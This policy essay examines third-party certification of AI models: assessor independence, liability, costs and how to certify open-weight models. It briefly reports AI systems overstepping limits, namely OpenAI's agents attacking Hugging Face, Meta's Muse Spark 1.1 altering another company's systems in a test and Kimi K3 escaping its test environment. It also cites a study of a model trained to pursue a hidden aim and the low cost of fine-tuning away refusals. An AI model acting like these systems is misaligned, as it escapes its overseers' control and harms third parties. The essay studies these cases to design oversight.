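Critics can argue that AI tests are too immature to support certification. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) favours outside assessment but calls doing it effectively an open problem. Tests often fail to measure what assessors intend, it is hard to predict how people will use a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. The Center has set out eight conditions for effective assessment, and it considers both better science and carefully designed rules essential. Cooley adds that an AI auditor has to evaluate judgements about catastrophic risk and whether precautions work.

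Supporters can reply that some certificates don't require such judgements. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept the results and reported them to the right people. An auditor can also check whether a developer had licences for its training data. These checks are worthwhile even while nobody can certify that a model is safe, as long as nobody advertises them as proof of safety.

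Researchers can also improve the science of assessment by testing the assessors. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could send the model requests but had neither the weights nor the training data, failed. One planted fault isn't enough to estimate how often assessors miss such faults, but a licensing body could repeat the exercise with many models and publish each assessor's results. That would supply the missing figure in the calculation above, at least for the kinds of fault that people know how to plant. It would also let careful assessors build a better record than careless ones before a disaster happens.

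### Who should choose and pay the assessor?

A developer that chooses its own assessor has a reason to choose a lenient one, and the assessor has a reason to keep its client happy. All the laws that allow payment forbid making it depend on the result. California also limits IVOs to reasonable market rates, and Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other. These rules prevent the crudest bribery, but an auditor that reports problems may still lose next year's contract.

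METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how hard it can be to keep an assessor independent. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for the inquiry. It spent them on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Free credits aren't income, and METR couldn't easily have examined so much material without them. But an assessor that needs so much help from the company it is investigating depends on that company's goodwill, and a model might miss faults common to its family. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring developers to provide such resources and by having assessors check a sample with another company's model.

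Developers who can choose their assessor can also try again with another. Suppose a developer hires two assessors, who each independently catch 80% of dangerous models, and shows buyers only the better result. Of the 100 dangerous models, 36 will get past at least one of the two, whereas only 20 would get past a single assessor. Nearly all safe models pass as well, so the chance that a certified model is dangerous rises from 2.3% to 3.9%. Illinois limits this by requiring developers to publish each audit report they receive under the law. California's SB 813 doesn't require a developer to reveal an unfavourable assessment, so a buyer there should ask how many assessors the developer hired.

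Supporters of private auditing often point to accountants, who also take fees from the companies they examine. The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors protect their reputations because a single fraud can destroy them, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the threat of ruin didn't stop Andersen from approving false accounts, and Enron paid it more for consulting and other work than for the audit. In response, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect auditors, banned them from selling many other services to audit clients, and required the partner in charge to change every five years.

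AI audit laws have not gone as far. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final summary of the law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit and a general rule against interests that would impair independence. The narrower ban may be a concession to the shortage of experts in the field, but it still lets auditors try to impress a company they hope to work for after the audit.

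An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that a different arrangement works better. Factories there used to hire their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, some factories instead received an auditor chosen at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AI systems are harder to measure than factory emissions, but a state could copy the random choice, the common fund and the repeat checks. It might need to keep a list of assessors for each speciality, since few can test for everything.

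Governments could also appoint the experts themselves. Stan notes that Europe named 60 independent experts in June 2026 under the AI Act. Government appointment removes the commercial tie, but a government that wants its country to win the AI race may also have reasons to be lenient.

### Capture

An assessor can lose its independence even when nobody offers it money. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, so losing one client could ruin a small verifier. The people best able to assess a frontier model have often worked for one of these companies or hope to. King welcomes the prospect of former AI company engineers founding IVOs. These engineers would know where to look for problems, but they would also be judging their former colleagues.

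The companies may influence the standards too. SB 813 guarantees their engineers a place in its working groups, where they can offer knowledge that officials lack but also argue for tests that their own models already pass. The law balances them with safety experts and requires a report to the legislature on the groups' findings. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry. These reports could reveal a loss of independence, but Congress or the Under Secretary would still have to act on them.

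### Should a certificate protect against lawsuits?

Developers have little reason to pay for a voluntary test unless it brings them something. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill, and Fathom regards legal clarity as one of the rewards for developers that volunteer. An early version of the bill could have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

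The danger is that they would look for the cheapest test that gave them the protection. In the example above, the weaker test lets three times as many dangerous models through, but its certificate would be just as useful in court. Victims would then bear the losses from the test's mistakes. California's final law avoids this by letting a court consider that an audit took place without making the audit decisive. A developer can get some credit for a rigorous audit, and the injured person's lawyers can still show that a particular audit was worthless.

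The federal bill would protect the verifiers instead. PolicyRisk reports that it would give IVOs broad immunity, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few small organisations could afford to assess a model that might cause a billion dollars of damage. But under this rule, a careless verifier would risk losing only its licence. Congress could make careless IVOs liable up to a fixed amount and require them to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to find out which verifiers do good work.

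### What would it cost small companies?

Most compulsory rules exempt small developers. Illinois requires audits only of developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and the federal audits would apply only to those that spend at least $1 billion. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would need neither audit.

But voluntary certificates can become compulsory in practice. If hospitals begin to demand one, a small supplier must pay for it or lose their business, while a large competitor can spread the cost over more customers. To limit duplication, SB 813 lets companies reuse an assessment they prepared for a similar requirement. Buyers can help by asking for a certificate only where the risk justifies it.

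Small auditors face costs as well. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) records the state's 2025 estimate that running an earlier version of the bill's scheme would cost the state $5–10 million a year. Auditors will pay registration fees towards the final scheme. High fees could leave the market to big accounting firms, which have plenty of experience with internal controls but less with testing models for dangerous abilities.

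Exempting companies by size has its own risk, since a small company can build a dangerous model. King points out that a laboratory could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue and still not count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act, which requires both high spending and high revenue. He would let either one trigger the stricter assessment. He also wants the Under Secretary to be able to lower the computing threshold that defines a frontier model, which the bill allows her only to raise. Otherwise, a developer that found a way to train an equally capable model with less computing could escape every duty in the Act.

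## Can certification cover a model that anyone can change?

An assessor who certifies an AI model has tested one set of weights. For a closed model this can be enough, because the developer runs the same weights for all its customers and can tell the assessor when it changes them. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and the result is a model the assessor has never tested.

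A digital signature can show whether a copy of a model is identical to the certified one, but that is a poor guide to whether the copy is safe. The quantized copies that people run at home fail the check, although they usually behave much like the original. The amount of retraining is also a poor guide to safety, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and a lot of it may only improve the model's Portuguese.

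An ordinary certificate states that the risk posed by a model's certified weights does not exceed the highest acceptable level. Once the weights are public, people also need to know the risk after any change that somebody might make, and no assessor can test every possible change. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, and warn that standard tests often miss this.

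Certifiers could assess the worst version of a model that someone could realistically make, the developer's process, each hosted service, or the modified models themselves. To compare these options, suppose a company publishes a model called Alder. A hospital fine-tunes Alder on its own paperwork to rewrite doctors' notes in plain language. A criminal gang removes Alder's refusals and trains it to break into computers.

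### Certifying the worst version

An assessor can play the attacker, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss, and certify the model only if the most dangerous version is still acceptable. The certificate would then state that R(b) ≤ L, where

R(b) = the highest r(W + Δ) among all changes that cost no more than b

R(b) can only rise as the budget b grows. With unlimited money the gang could train a new model from scratch, so a certificate without a limit on b would give no information specific to Alder. A very low limit would also be useless, since removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs only about $1,200 by one estimate. The certificate would have to state its budget, and it would need an expiry date because the same money buys more computing and better methods every year.

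This is the only one of the four answers that covers the gang's copy. It also covers the hospital's copy, but only for the dangers the assessor tested. The hospital still wouldn't know whether its version leaves a patient's allergy out of the summary.

The assessor's result is also only a minimum, because somebody else may find a more harmful change. Certifying a dangerous model by mistake does more harm when its weights are open. Suppose that 2.3% of certified models are dangerous, as with the better test in the earlier example. If a developer switches off a dangerous hosted model after three months, but people keep using dangerous open weights for three years, the open model exposes the public for twelve times as long. To keep the expected exposure the same as for hosted models, only about 0.2% of certified open models could be dangerous.

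### Certifying the developer's process

An assessor could instead check how the company prepares its releases, including whether it set its danger thresholds before testing, whether it filtered the training data, and whether anyone in the company could stop the release. Because this kind of certificate describes the company and not the weights, fine-tuning doesn't invalidate it. For the same reason, it gives no information about the hospital's copy or the gang's.

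The EU's Code of Practice could be a basis for such a certificate. According to Özcan and colleagues, it advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Since developers can hardly monitor open models after release, the Code encourages them to focus on early safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on their models. Alder's developer might warn the hospital that fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, and the hospital could then test for this.

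A process certificate would improve on current practice, since RAND's review found that few developers evaluate their open-weight models thoroughly. One audit could also cover several models. But a company can follow its procedures and still publish a dangerous model if it has set its thresholds too high.

### Certifying hosted services

A certificate for a hosted open model can be as strong as one for a closed model. The host runs the weights with filters, logs and security controls, so an assessor can test the whole service, retest it later, and withdraw the certificate if the host changes something important. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that hosts may also offer contractual protections and support, though customers then have to consider how the host handles their data.

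This suits the hospital well. It could have a cloud company run its version of Alder and ask an assessor to test that service with realistic patient notes. Or it could run Alder on its own servers and have the assessor test it there, which would keep the notes in the building but cost more than sharing a certified service. The gang would run its copy privately and never apply for a certificate.

### Reassessing modified models

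A regulator could require a new assessment after someone changes a model, but it has to define how much change triggers one. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the supplier of a new one if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The Biden administration tried a similar approach in a January 2025 export rule, which the Trump administration said in May that it would rescind. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule did not control published weights or most models derived from them. It covered a derived model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computing used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

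Harmful changes take far less computing than the European threshold. The hostile fine-tuning in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments took about 0.06% of the computing used to train the original model, and the threshold is 600 times higher. If regulators lowered the threshold far enough to include such attacks, they would also have to assess an enormous number of harmless adaptations.

It would make more sense to base the threshold for assessment on what people do with the model. A regulator could require an assessment of any version that handles patients' records, however little its weights have changed. It could also require one when somebody trains a model on dangerous biology. A hospital or an honest laboratory would comply, but a criminal gang would not.

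| What the certifier assesses | The hospital's copy of Alder | The gang's copy of Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Worst realistic version | Covered for the dangers tested, but not for medical mistakes | Covered up to the stated budget |
| Developer's process | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hosted service | Covered if an assessor tests the service | Not covered |
| Modified model | Covered if medical use triggers an assessment, but not under a high computing threshold | Not covered, because the gang won't apply |

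The most capable models need a worst-case assessment before release, because nothing else in the table deals with the gang. The hospital also needs an assessment of its own service. A single certificate for "Alder" could not cover both, though a buyer might wrongly assume that it did.

### Who is responsible for a modified copy?

Cooley observes that many regulatory frameworks don't yet distinguish open-weight models from proprietary ones, though the EU's partial exemption for open-source models is an exception. The American laws on developers and auditors mostly define whom they cover by computing power and money. California's SB 53 defines deploying a model to include letting others copy or modify it, so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights has the same duty to report on it as one that sells access.

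Under the Illinois law, Meta would need a yearly audit if it published a frontier model, while a start-up with little revenue would not. The federal FRONTIER Act would also exempt small open developers from audits. In California, an open developer can hire a designated verifier but doesn't have to.

These laws do much less about modified copies. Under SB 53, a developer's fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold, but someone is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves. Neither the hospital nor the gang would come close to that threshold. An Illinois audit would cover modified copies only if the company had promised in its safety framework to consider them.

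Legislators could assign responsibility according to what each party can control. Alder's developer would be responsible for changes that it could have foreseen and tested, such as the removal of refusals. The hospital would be responsible for its fine-tuning and for how its staff use the result. Without a division like this, the developer can blame the hospital for changing the model, and the hospital can blame the developer for not warning it.

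### The US exemption

In July 2024 the Commerce Department's NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to monitor their risks and be ready to act. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers can volunteer their models for government testing. The order lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency.

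On 4 August, officials told leading AI companies that the government would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) reported that the government's review covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Chinese open models are also exempt, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). Xinhua adds that open models might still face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

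Despite the exemption, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.3, an open model, in September. But Z.ai had already published the weights, so the results could not influence the decision to release them.

Trump and a group of AI executives then signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the accord includes internal and external reviews, but that its details were not available that day. The heads of Nvidia and Meta, which both publish model weights, attended the White House lunch.

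Supporters of the exemption want to keep American open models competitive. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called such models enormously useful and said that any regulatory system would be out of date within 48 hours of completing its process, Guancha reports. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying that businesses across many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Small developers would have to spend time and money on a review, and a voluntary one would not bind a Chinese laboratory that declined to take part.

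Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes both banning open models and exempting them from review. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that developers must reduce their models' risks whether or not they publish the weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's internal systems during a cybersecurity test. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that to exempt the newer model from the same testing. Security researchers say Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it didn't enter anyone else's system.

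The usual objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning or distilling it. This is true, but the comparison is weaker than he suggests, since a closed model's developer can watch for such attempts and close the accounts involved. A more convincing answer is that reviewers should test what a model can do without its safeguards, and that this test matters more for an open model because its safeguards are easier to remove.

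The exemption also creates a bad incentive. A company whose model might do badly in a review could avoid the review by publishing the weights, and it can't reverse that decision.

Anthropic wants compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, by a supporter of open weights, notes that Dario Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It argues that the two sides disagree less about whether open weights can create risk than about when the risk justifies restricting a release. Much would depend on what it means to give open and closed models the same test. If testers examined every model only as its developer supplied it, open models would look safer than they are. It would be fairer to the public to hold every model to the same limit on public risk, but testers would then have to test open models after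 tampering, and more of them would fail.

### China's rules

China already regulates hosted services more closely than most countries do. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say the rules focus more on matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

President Xi's July speech did not settle the future of open weights. Webster points out that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and concludes that officials found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open releases spread Chinese technology abroad. They also suit companies that have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models.

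Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy, because the government already monitors the platforms where they would have to organise. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change it. If so, a serious attack using an open model might lead to restrictions in China sooner than foreign pressure would.

### What enforcement can reach

A failed assessment matters only if somebody can act on it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), published in the online journal Lawfare, Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. In *Where the Weight Lies* (Lawfare, November 2026), Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask what a ban on open weights would look like, whether anyone could carry it out and what it would mean for countries' digital independence.

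| Measure | What it can reach | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | New downloads of the original and of its known descendants | Copies already downloaded, renamed copies and foreign sites |
| Duties on cloud companies | Customers who rent machines to run large models | Small models, private data centres and foreign clouds |
| Export controls | Chips, access to hosted models and weights that nobody has published | Published weights, and misuse at home |
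| Procurement bans | Government agencies and their suppliers | Everyone else |
| A general ban | Companies and universities that obey the law | Criminals with a copy, and people abroad |

MacCarthy emphasises the first two measures. He argues that bad actors would have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a company's cloud, and that US law can reach both. He is often right about very large models, since few gangs own enough processors to hold one like Kimi K3. But a cloud company that rents out bare machines doesn't normally see what its customers run on them, so it would have to check their identities, inspect their work or both. Those checks wouldn't affect small models that people run at home.

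He also compares a ban on dangerous models with gun control, which has improved safety even though some criminals still obtain guns. The comparison supports stopping new downloads, which would deter casual users. It is less helpful for copies already in circulation, because police can reduce the supply of guns by seizing them, but anyone can duplicate a model file for free.

An export control required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's hosted models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so in June 2026 it switched both models off for everyone. Officials lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while people could get comparable models elsewhere. The order had an immediate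 effect only because Anthropic still held the weights and could switch the models off, which it couldn't have done if it had published them.

An article in Just Security argues that controls on open releases would require developers to verify who their users were, which would destroy open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. An American ban on publication would also hurt other governments, many of which have built national projects on models from Meta or Google.

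Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in October that the government had neither banned Chinese models nor put their developers on the Entity List. However, Lawfare quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table". Congress is considering narrower measures. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A clause in the Senate's proposed defence bill would have the Pentagon exclude models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu.

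The defence clause is unusual because it also covers "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. Defining these models by ancestry avoids the problem of computing thresholds, but officials would need to know each model's ancestry. They might struggle to decide whether Thinking Machines' Inkling counts as substantially derived from Kimi K2.5. Ancestry is also a poor measure of danger, since a harmless translation model could fail the test and a dangerous American model could pass.

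A licensing system for weights might also face a constitutional challenge in the US. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read weights that way, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. He still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. These could include published criteria, a short deadline for the decision and a quick appeal to a court.

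None of these measures can recall a copy. A government that wants to prevent serious harm therefore has to intervene before publication, while the developer still has the only copy of the weights. Enforcement after publication can keep a dangerous model out of ordinary businesses and slow its spread, but it is much less effective.

### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes deciding before publication how open a model can be. Developers could open a model only if credible evidence showed that they could control the risks. How open it could be would depend on its abilities and on how safe its developer had shown it to be. Developers, funders and hosting platforms would build and distribute the models. Safety institutes and experts in fields such as biosecurity would set the thresholds and assess the models, while governments would enforce the rules and prepare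 society for misuse.

They object to treating all open-weight models alike. Among the ten most downloaded text models in their study, the largest had about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest. Size is only a rough guide to danger, but a rule strict enough for the largest model would be unreasonably strict for the smallest.

The four kinds of certificate could fit into such a system. A small model with no dangerous abilities might need only documentation. A more capable one would need a worst-case assessment before its developer published the weights. If the model failed, the developer could still offer it through certified hosts or publish a filtered version.

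The middle tier, where approved people receive the weights under agreed conditions, is the hardest to defend. LLaMA's weights leaked under such an arrangement. If a leak would be catastrophic, approved researchers should work on the developer's computers and never receive a copy. The system also needs common thresholds. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can currently judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing.

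### If one country does not take part

Countries face the same problem as companies. A strict rule in one country delays a dangerous release only until somebody elsewhere publishes an equally capable model. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American rule that applied only to American companies would currently delay very little. But if a US company wanted to publish a model as capable as the best closed ones, the rule might delay open access to that level of capability by several months, judging by how far open models have trailed closed ones in cyber tests.

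An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would instead steer the world towards Chinese models. Hedlin agrees, and wants the US to lead in making open models safer. He suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety standards, and pay only on delivery. This would give developers a reason to seek a demanding certificate without requiring one. The money would be wasted, though, if the safety standard tested only unmodified weights.

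These arguments count against a unilateral ban, but they are weaker against a testing requirement. Most American models would presumably pass and remain available, so users would have less reason to switch to Chinese ones.

MacCarthy would make access to the US market depend on compliance for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. That would give Chinese developers that sell hosted services in America a reason to cooperate, but it would have less influence on a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing there. He therefore also wants an agreement with China, limited to shared dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Hedlin thinks such a deal would be easier if both countries had leading open models, because each would then be restricting its own models too.

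Open weights would make part of such an agreement unusually easy to check. If a Chinese institute certified a model, American testers could download the same file, repeat the worst-case test and publish any mistake they found. But they could do this only after the release, too late to stop people from copying the model. To catch the mistake in time, each country would have to let the other's testers examine its most capable models before release.
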